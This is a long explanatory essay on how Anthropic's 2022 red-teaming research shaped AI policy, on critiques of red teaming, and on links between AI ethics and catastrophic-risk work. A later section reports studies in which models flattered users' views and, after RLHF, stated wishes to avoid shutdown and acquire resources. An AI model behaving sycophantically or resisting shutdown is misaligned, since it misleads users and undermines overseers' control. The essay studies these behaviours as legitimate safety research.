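In July 2023, between the announcement and the conference, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to have employees and outsiders red team their models for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. But according to the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2,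 so a company that was behind its competitors could release its best model yet without having promised to test it.

A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published that September, closed this gap by covering any generative model more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions were meant to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them. Neither was legally binding, and Fortune (2023) noted that the July commitments called for some outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

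The companies also promised to set up or join a forum to develop shared safety standards. Days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its work on best practices for red teaming resembles what Anthropic's researchers had requested in the August paper, but a body founded and funded by AI developers isn't the neutral forum they wanted.

President Biden took the next step on October 30, 2023, when he issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." It listed harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse among those flaws, so it covered both the everyday harms Anthropic had studied and the surprises Anthropic had warned about. The order directed the Department of Commerce and other agencies to write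 guidelines for such tests. It also directed companies to share the results of red-team tests on certain powerful models with the government (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*).

This reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under it (Federal Register, 2025). The computing program for researchers also began under Biden's order but continued, perhaps because it fits the new administration's aim of American leadership in AI.

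### From voluntary promises to law

Ganguli and colleagues recommended starting with voluntary best practices and later turning them into standards and legislation. The European Union has come closest to doing this. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, another name for much of what red teams do. The requirement took effect in August 2025.

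In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it is obeying the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. The chapter on safety applies only to the most powerful models and concentrates on four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
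- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Under the code, developers must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that limit and report to the EU's AI Office. They usually also have to use independent evaluators. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it or withhold the model. Biden's order had required companies to report their test results, but not to act on them.

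The United States has no comparable federal law, but California passed a comparable state law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal programs into law.

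In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October called the result a licensing system in practice.

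The government can now influence a release decision, which no American agency could do in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues had imagined agreed practices gradually becoming formal rules, but in this case officials intervened before the public had seen any rules. The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

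### Anthropic's experiments on itself

The February paper suggested that AI companies give outsiders a say in whether to release a model. One option was an oversight body that could publicly censure the company if it ignored advice. Another was a board with members representing civil society or academia.

In September 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which closely resembles the 2022 proposal. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic had been working on the idea since its early days, so the paper may reflect that work more than it inspired the trust.

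The trust differs from the proposal in who gains power. Civil society groups and universities don't choose the trustees, and the first two directors the trust appointed were business leaders, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent in 2024 and Reed Hastings of Netflix in 2025. The trust could still restrain the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

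Anthropic also published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with security and safety measures. If a model reached a level before the measures were ready, Anthropic said it would pause training or hold back the model. The policy concerns catastrophic risks rather than the toxic and biased text that makes up most of the 2022 data.

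The company has changed this policy several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A rewritten version made the process more flexible and set out which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applied its third level of protection for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it |
| February 2026 | A third version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and added regular risk reports and public safety goals |

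Anthropic argued in 2026 that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Critics saw this as abandoning the policy's most important promise. Both views support the February paper's claim that competition gives companies strong reasons to release models despite uncertainty. A company that writes itself a rule against doing so can change the rule when following it hurts its business. That makes the case for outside regulation stronger than it looked in 2022, when Anthropic's researchers presented company governance and government action as complementary experiments.

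### Public testers and better tools

Ganguli and colleagues also wanted governments to measure what deployed models can do and to support independent auditing. In November 2023 Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release.

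The American institute continued after Biden's order ended, but the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It still lacks a secure legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

These institutes have also helped with the proposal for better tools. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of language models. It mostly makes known tests easier to run and compare, whereas Ganguli and colleagues particularly wanted evaluations that search for abilities nobody has listed. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, is closer to that. It uses one AI model to hold many varied conversations with another and a third to flag worrying behavior. Its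 search is wider than a fixed test but still limited by the instructions a person writes telling the first model what to explore.

The call for research into capabilities that appear abruptly has had the clearest documented effect. Wei and colleagues cited the February paper four months later, when they collected their examples of emergent abilities. Researchers have learned much about measurement from the resulting dispute over whether the jumps are real, but the dispute has not produced the early warning sign that Ganguli and colleagues hoped for. The idea also entered policy through the July 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to share information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities."

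### The case against relying on red teaming

As governments relied more on red teaming, researchers increasingly questioned whether it justified that reliance. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises by companies and at DEF CON, including Anthropic's 2022 study, along with 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater," meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

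One objection is that the term "red teaming" is too vague to regulate. Biden's order mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition didn't say which harms to look for, who should take part, how much time and access they need, or how to report what they find. Two companies could therefore do very different amounts of work and both truthfully say they had red teamed a model.

The choice of harms is equally loose. Feffer and colleagues separated risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, from risks that almost everyone considers unacceptable, such as leaking private information.

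| Kind of risk studied | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the harm | 69 | 66% |
| Nearly everyone agrees | 19 | 18% |
| Both | 14 | 13% |
| Neither | 2 | 2% |

They thought this emphasis took attention away from less contested dangers. Their categories are debatable. They count instructions for building a bomb as a matter of disagreement because the answer may be acceptable in some contexts, but most governments would put bombs near the top of their list of dangers. Still, the figures show that researchers have often tested for harms whose boundaries are hard to agree on, which makes the results harder to use in law.

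The testers' circumstances also affect what they find. Crowdworkers with little time tend to repeat attacks that work easily, and Feffer and colleagues cited Anthropic's study as an example. Risks that are harder to test may therefore remain untested even after thousands of attempts. Experts can explore these risks in more depth, but the company that chooses the experts also influences which risks they explore.

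Selective publication makes these gaps hard for outsiders to notice. Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific harmful examples, and only Anthropic's 2022 study released its full set of attacks. None reported its full costs. Companies also said little about how they fixed the faults, so readers often could not tell whether a known problem remained in the product.

The most serious policy objection is that nobody has to act on the findings. Every exercise found harmful behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that a company's own team has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend stopping a release usually have no power to stop one.

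The six cases show that a company can find serious faults and release the model anyway, but not how often testing delays or prevents a release. The researchers found the cases by searching public reports, most of them about products that companies had released or were preparing to release. That search would probably have missed a company that quietly abandoned a model after a bad test.

Friedler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after watching DEF CON and interviewing people involved. In their view, red teaming works when everyone can agree that something has gone wrong, as when a model reveals a credit card number. It works poorly for qualities such as fairness, because participants will disagree about whether a given reply is unfair. It also can't certify a model, since a test covers only what the testers tried.

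A policy brief published by the research institute Data & Society made four recommendations: combine red teaming with other methods such as outside audits and public consultation, give external groups access, state what a test can't assess, and have staff and money ready to fix the problems it finds. A note in the brief cites Anthropic's August paper among the works that had promoted red teaming as a response to AI's risks. This documents some influence, although on people who were warning policymakers not to expect too much from red teaming.

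*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) added that the public knows very little about who does this work or which values guide it. Anthropic's 2022 study is a partial exception, because it published the workers' instructions, pay and some of their demographics. Even so, the company's researchers called for wider discussion of "Who should red team and why?"

### What defenders reply

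Feffer and colleagues criticized red teaming, but they wanted governments to define it properly and add other tests rather than abandon it. In all six of their cases, they found that it had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, published in 2025 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, took a similar view. It called red teaming "an important tool" for assessing safety and security risks, whatever the new administration's priorities.

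Defenders can also answer part of the complaint about vagueness, because testers need some loose instructions to find faults that nobody expected. Anthropic deliberately left its instructions open in 2022 to encourage creativity. Feffer and colleagues recognized this trade-off. DEF CON's precise challenges gave critics the clear success conditions they wanted, but prevented the kind of discovery for which the February paper had recommended red teaming. A regulator could reasonably require both a fixed set of tests, to compare companies, and a period of open attack.

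The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* reports that later work by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance found that red teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development than when it examines a finished one. If so, counting canceled releases misses much of red teaming's value, because the count leaves out faults that companies fixed before they could become a reason to cancel.

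The UK AI Security Institute's tests give this argument some support, since safeguards on biological weapons became much harder to break while outsiders were attacking them. But safeguards on other subjects improved more slowly, as critics would expect when companies can choose which findings to act on.

The lack of a duty to act on red-teaming results is a fault in the rules rather than in the method. A building inspection has the same weakness if the owner may ignore its findings. The European code addresses this by tying test results to a limit on acceptable risk, though developers have considerable freedom in setting that limit.

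### Are there common standards in 2026?

Researchers and companies still have no generally accepted standard for red teaming. The European code is the most developed set of rules, but it covers only the most powerful models and a short list of severe risks. A company that wants to test an ordinary chatbot for bullying, bias or bad medical advice can find plenty of guidance but no agreed procedure or passing score.

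The August paper raised the question of what counts as a successful attack, and four years later Wan and colleagues found that researchers still define success in incompatible ways. Their review also shows that researchers rarely check for evasiveness, the main fault of Anthropic's early assistants. Of the 76 papers in the review, 66 reported how often attacks succeeded, but only three measured whether the model was still useful. The review omits industry reports, so practice inside companies may be better.

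Wan and colleagues recommended modest steps that don't require a shared definition of harm. Researchers should state their own definition, choose a scoring program that fits it, check the program against a small sample labeled by people, and publish its exact instructions, version and cutoff. When comparing models, they should consider using more than one scoring program. Readers could then at least see why two studies disagree.

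There has been less progress on publishing the results. Ganguli and colleagues predicted in 2022 that publishing would get harder, because more capable models would produce findings that are more dangerous to share. Companies now often describe their tests in long reports that accompany new models, but they choose which examples to include. Under the European code, the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public does. Companies have good reason to keep a working method for making a weapon secret, but secrecy can also hide a weak test, and outsiders still have no neutral forum for debating what should stay secret.

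## Did the papers join the study of everyday harms to the study of catastrophic risk?

The experiments in the three papers were about insults, stereotypes, bad advice and unfair predictions, and none studied a catastrophe. Terrorism was one of the rarer subjects in the labeled sample of attacks. But Anthropic's founders started the company because they worried about much more powerful systems, and the papers contain the parts of an argument that connects everyday harms to that worry.

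### An argument in five steps

The researchers never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the three papers, it runs as follows:

1. Developers can measure some of the harm that models do now. The April and August papers used people's choices and ratings for this, and the February paper used a toxicity classifier and a comparison of error rates by race.
2. Some of these measurements change with model size. Toxicity and racial bias rose with size in the February paper. In the August paper, the preference model scored larger RLHF models as less harmful under attack.
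3. Larger models also gain abilities that nobody predicted or thought to test for. This is the main claim of the February paper.
4. Future models may therefore do kinds of harm that present ones can't. Ganguli and colleagues wrote at the start of the August paper that the "scope of possible harms" would probably grow, and cited the February paper as support.
5. Finding and reducing today's harms is therefore practice for dealing with worse ones. The August paper comes closest to this conclusion. It called for shared rules on red teaming partly because tests of more capable systems may uncover "increasingly undesirable harms."

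The first two steps are based on measurements, though the August trend appears on only one of that study's two measures. The third and fourth are partly inference, because the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly were harmless.

Nobody tested the fifth step in 2022. Some of the experience probably carries over to catastrophic risk, such as how to instruct attackers, protect them from distress and decide what to publish. The labels carry over less well, because they depend on people who can recognize harm. A crowdworker who can recognize an insult can't tell whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work.

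### Ties to research on fairness

Most researchers who worried about AI in 2022 belonged to one of two groups. The "AI ethics" group studied discrimination, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. The "AI safety" group focused on whether people could control far more capable systems, and on catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Anthropic came from the second group but borrowed a good deal from the first in its papers.

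The February paper appeared at FAccT, the main conference on AI ethics, where Bender, Gebru and colleagues had presented their "stochastic parrots" paper a year earlier. Its experiment on predicting reoffending used data, wording and measures of bias from earlier work on fairness.

Anthropic released the red-team transcripts with a datasheet, a documentation format proposed by Timnit Gebru and others in AI ethics. According to the datasheet, the company's Societal Impacts and Alignment research groups created the dataset together. This collaboration is firmer evidence of a link than the choice of conference, because the same conversations served both to study harms and to train safer models.

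Ganguli and colleagues also thanked Gebru, along with people known for work on catastrophic risk such as Helen Toner and Luke Muehlhauser, for detailed comments on drafts of the February paper. They noted that critics of organizations deploying large models had been "directly harmed for voicing their concerns," apparently referring to Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 after a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper. But commenting on a draft doesn't imply agreement with it, and Gebru soon raised serious objections to the kind of work Anthropic was doing.

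### The case against Anthropic's approach

Late in 2022, Gebru attacked effective altruism in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, writing that it was driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems." The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe. One of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, had led a $580 million investment in Anthropic that April, before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

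Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended the criticism to the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argued that engineers can test a product with a specific purpose but can't properly test "undefined systems" for safety. They considered building such a system unsafe from the start because nobody can design a test for what it should and shouldn't do. As summarized by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they recommended "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

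The February paper starts from nearly the same problem, which is that people can use a general model in ways its developers never considered, and fixed tests will miss some of those uses. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that developers should test more widely, while Gebru and Torres concluded that developers shouldn't build such systems. The two groups therefore disagree about whether wider testing can ever be good enough, which none of Anthropic's three papers tried to establish.

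Critics can fairly say that the February paper took further scaling as given. It called the rapid spread of ever larger models "the current situation we must start from." None of its five proposals would have slowed that spread directly. In its proposal on computing power for academics, the paper considered public facilities for models "substantially larger than the current frontier." Ganguli and colleagues defended this as a realistic forecast, because companies had strong reasons to build the models anyway. But Anthropic was one of those companies, so the forecast was partly about its own choices.

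Gebru and Torres also trace the goal of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related beliefs, including effective altruism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, states their charge that people in this movement use the language of safety "to evade accountability."

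Another objection is that Anthropic treated harm as only a matter of bad text. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued against a narrowly technical approach to safety in the journal *Science* in July 2023. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, calls their alternative "sociotechnical," meaning that it studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. By this standard, a harmlessness score leaves out most of what matters. A prediction about a defendant does little damage in a laboratory but can do a great deal in a courtroom, depending on whether a judge relies on it and whether the defendant can challenge it.

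In the August paper, Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had tested only a chat assistant and had not explored harms from models built into larger sociotechnical systems. In the February paper, they warned against drawing conclusions about real courts from the reoffending data they used without considering the justice system as a whole.

Developers' control over the definition of harm also drew criticism. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what was harmful, but it chose the workers, wrote their instructions, trained the model that scored the results and decided what to publish. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar helped organize, noted that much AI safety work omits community advocacy groups, which may know things that developers don't.

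### What the February paper set aside

Ganguli and colleagues said they had left three subjects out of the February paper: the human labor of creating and labeling training data, the ethics of hardware supply chains, and the environmental cost of training. They added that scaling laws would probably affect all three significantly. In a footnote, they left open who would receive the economic value of the models and wrote that they did not mean to imply that everyone would benefit.

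These omissions matter because the paper was about the consequences of building larger models, which usually need more hardware and energy. Leaving out labor is especially awkward because the research program depended on crowdworkers. TIME reports that Gebru's institute has two main research subjects, one of which is the industry's reliance on poorly paid workers in insecure jobs. The August paper partly filled this gap by reporting its own workers' pay and the steps taken to protect them, but it did not examine the rest of the industry.

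The exclusions also limit the five-step argument, which can connect present and future harms only if they appear in a model's output. Red teaming would not detect underpaid workers or a power plant's emissions.

### Replies from both directions

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies as a sympathizer to Gebru and Torres. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, but objects to treating everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who believe that AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will make it a priority, while those who don't will worry more about climate change.

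This is a reasonable defense against the charge of a shared ideology, and a company's research can be sound whatever its founders' philosophy. But it doesn't address the engineering objection, which would still apply if nobody building AGI had ever heard of transhumanism.

Some people who fear catastrophe didn't want the two subjects joined either. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, wanted separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Yudkowsky suspected that bias researchers were widening the term "AI safety" to undermine work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on such risks, gave milder advice, which was to name the particular danger one means.

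Nelson answered that safety work by academics and technology companies had always covered a broad range of harms, and that the British government had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical paper from 2025, supports the broad view for a different reason, arguing that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines around bias, misinformation or privacy.

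Yudkowsky's advice to treat different problems differently is compatible with Anthropic's argument, because a company can use one method on two problems without pretending that they are the same. The method still has to work on both, and Anthropic's later research gives some evidence on whether it does.

### Testing for flattery and self-preservation

In December 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez, who had also worked on the August paper, published a much faster method for producing tests. A language model wrote the questions, software filtered them, and crowdworkers checked them. The method produced 154 sets of questions, and the crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

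The team used a single method to study both an everyday harm and behavior that could matter in a catastrophe. One part of the collection was a much larger version of Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes that Anthropic used again in its 2023 study of self-correction. Other parts tested whether models would say that they wanted more power or would object to being shut down.

The best-known results concern sycophancy, or flattery. Each prompt contained a short biography in which the user revealed an opinion about politics, philosophy or language research, followed by a multiple-choice question on that subject. A model that ignored the biography would agree with the user at the rate expected by chance. Anthropic's largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and language research. *From Preference Data to Personalization*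 (2026) credits this work with identifying sycophancy as a behavior that can get worse with scale.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated the three tests on Google's PaLM models, with 1,000 examples per test, and found the same trend. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. The growth was slowing, since both steps are roughly eightfold or ninefold increases in size. Training the models to follow instructions also made every one of them more sycophantic.

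The trend doesn't hold for every kind of sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested how long models held a position under repeated pushback from a user, and found that larger models gave way less. Tests by Yao and colleagues may explain the difference. Every base model they tested already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, but the tendency to drop an answer when a user objects came largely from later training. The 2022 questions put the user's view in the prompt, so they probably measured the first behavior. A company that used only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about the effect of size.

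The December paper also reported that larger models more often stated a wish to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and that RLHF made models more likely to state a wish to avoid being shut down. These results are further from everyday harm and harder to interpret. The models were answering questions and had no opportunity to prevent a shutdown. Their training text includes many stories about machines that resist being turned off, so the answers may partly imitate fiction. The answers were a reason to test how models act, but they were not evidence that any model would act on these stated wishes.

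The fifth step of the argument is weaker for sycophancy than for toxicity. People usually notice an insult and mark it down, but they may enjoy flattery and reward it, as the workers who produced Anthropic's helpfulness data did to some extent. Training a model on such ratings could reduce toxicity while increasing sycophancy. Practice in reducing visible harms therefore helps less with faults that users like or can't detect.

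### From crowdworkers to biologists

In the August paper, Ganguli and colleagues suggested that outside organizations with specialist knowledge could test models on subjects the crowdworkers couldn't judge. In July 2023, Anthropic described its first large effort of this type, which it called "frontier threats" red teaming. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours working with biosecurity experts to learn whether its models could help someone do serious biological harm.

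The experts found that the models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level information. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not all, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic also reported that changing the training and filtering the output made dangerous answers much less common.

Anthropic's 2023 red teaming is the most direct evidence that the 2022 methods could extend to catastrophic risks. In both years, people attacked a model, judged its replies, and passed what they learned to the developers. But in 2023 Anthropic had to replace the crowdworkers with experts, and it published a summary of the results instead of thousands of conversations, as it had in 2022. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trust the company about the later work.

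Success on one subject also doesn't guarantee success on another. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found uneven progress in companies' safeguards. A developer who gets better at preventing everyday harm may still need to work separately on each severe danger, and vice versa.

Anthropic later studied the two subjects in separate teams, the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts. The Societal Impacts team's work has stayed close to AI ethics. In December 2023 its researchers tested Claude 2 for discrimination. They used a language model to come up with 70 kinds of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a housing application, then varied the person's age, race and gender while keeping the other details the same.

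Without special instructions, Claude 2 tended to favor women and people who weren't white, and to disfavor older people. The effects were smaller when the researchers implied race and gender through a name instead of stating them. Reminding the model that discrimination is illegal, or telling it to ignore personal characteristics, greatly reduced the differences. The researchers wrote the test questions using a method from the December 2022 work, so methods also passed from research on future risks to research on fairness.

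However, the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers said they did not endorse using the model for such purposes. Lazar and Nelson's objection still applies, since a bank can treat two applicants unequally even if the model it uses treated them equally in a test.

Anthropic has also tried letting outsiders define good behavior. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. It trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social prejudice, and about equally capable. Anthropic presented this work at FAccT in 2024. The experiment partly addresses the complaint that the company alone decides what is harmful, but Anthropic still designed the process, turned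 the votes into training principles and decided which model to sell.

### Do the two fields work together now?

The most detailed evidence comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 6,442 about AI safety or ethics. Only 609, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list. The rest were split almost evenly between the two fields.

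Roytburg and Miller then found that 83.1% of co-author collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if people in this network had chosen co-authors regardless of field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

But the 83.1% probably doesn't cover everyone. Suppose there were 100 collaborations between two safety researchers. The 73.5% rate for safety researchers then implies about 36 collaborations between the fields, and the 68.2% rate for ethics researchers implies about 77 between two ethics researchers. Together, 177 of these 213 collaborations stay within a field, which is 83.1%. This calculation leaves out researchers whose papers used keywords from both fields. They made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, so the headline figure seems either to exclude about half of the researchers or to assign them to one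 field or the other.

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, then compared the results with those from the same network after shuffling the field labels at random.

| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
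| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics researchers linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows are weak evidence that this contact is unusually fragile, because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in the network, whatever their subject. The last row is better evidence of a gap, since researchers in different fields are harder to link than they would be by chance.

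The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out Anthropic's April and August papers, which the company released on its own. It also measures only co-authorship, so it would miss influence such as Gebru's on Anthropic's datasheet. The methods in Anthropic's papers are an exception to the general pattern, but the study can't show whether the papers led other safety researchers to do the same.

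Roytburg and Miller recommend tests that require both kinds of success at once, such as resisting jailbreaks while treating groups of people equally. Such tests would catch a model that became safer by refusing questions about minorities. Auditors found this fault in small models trained on Anthropic's 2022 preference data.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics object less to research on catastrophic risk than to the attention it gets. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

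In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then said how capable they thought AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they said how likely they thought these outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they answered all three questions.

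People thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
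| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce. Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests.

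*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to concerns about extinction, cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true." That goes too far, because the experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines. Critics also worry about grants, researchers' careers and lawmakers' time, and whatever goes to one danger is unavailable for the other, even if people can worry about both.

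Talking about everyday harms may be the better way to interest the public in AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. If they are right, people who mainly fear a catastrophe also have a practical reason to take present harms seriously, even if red teaming for insults teaches developers little about preventing a catastrophe.
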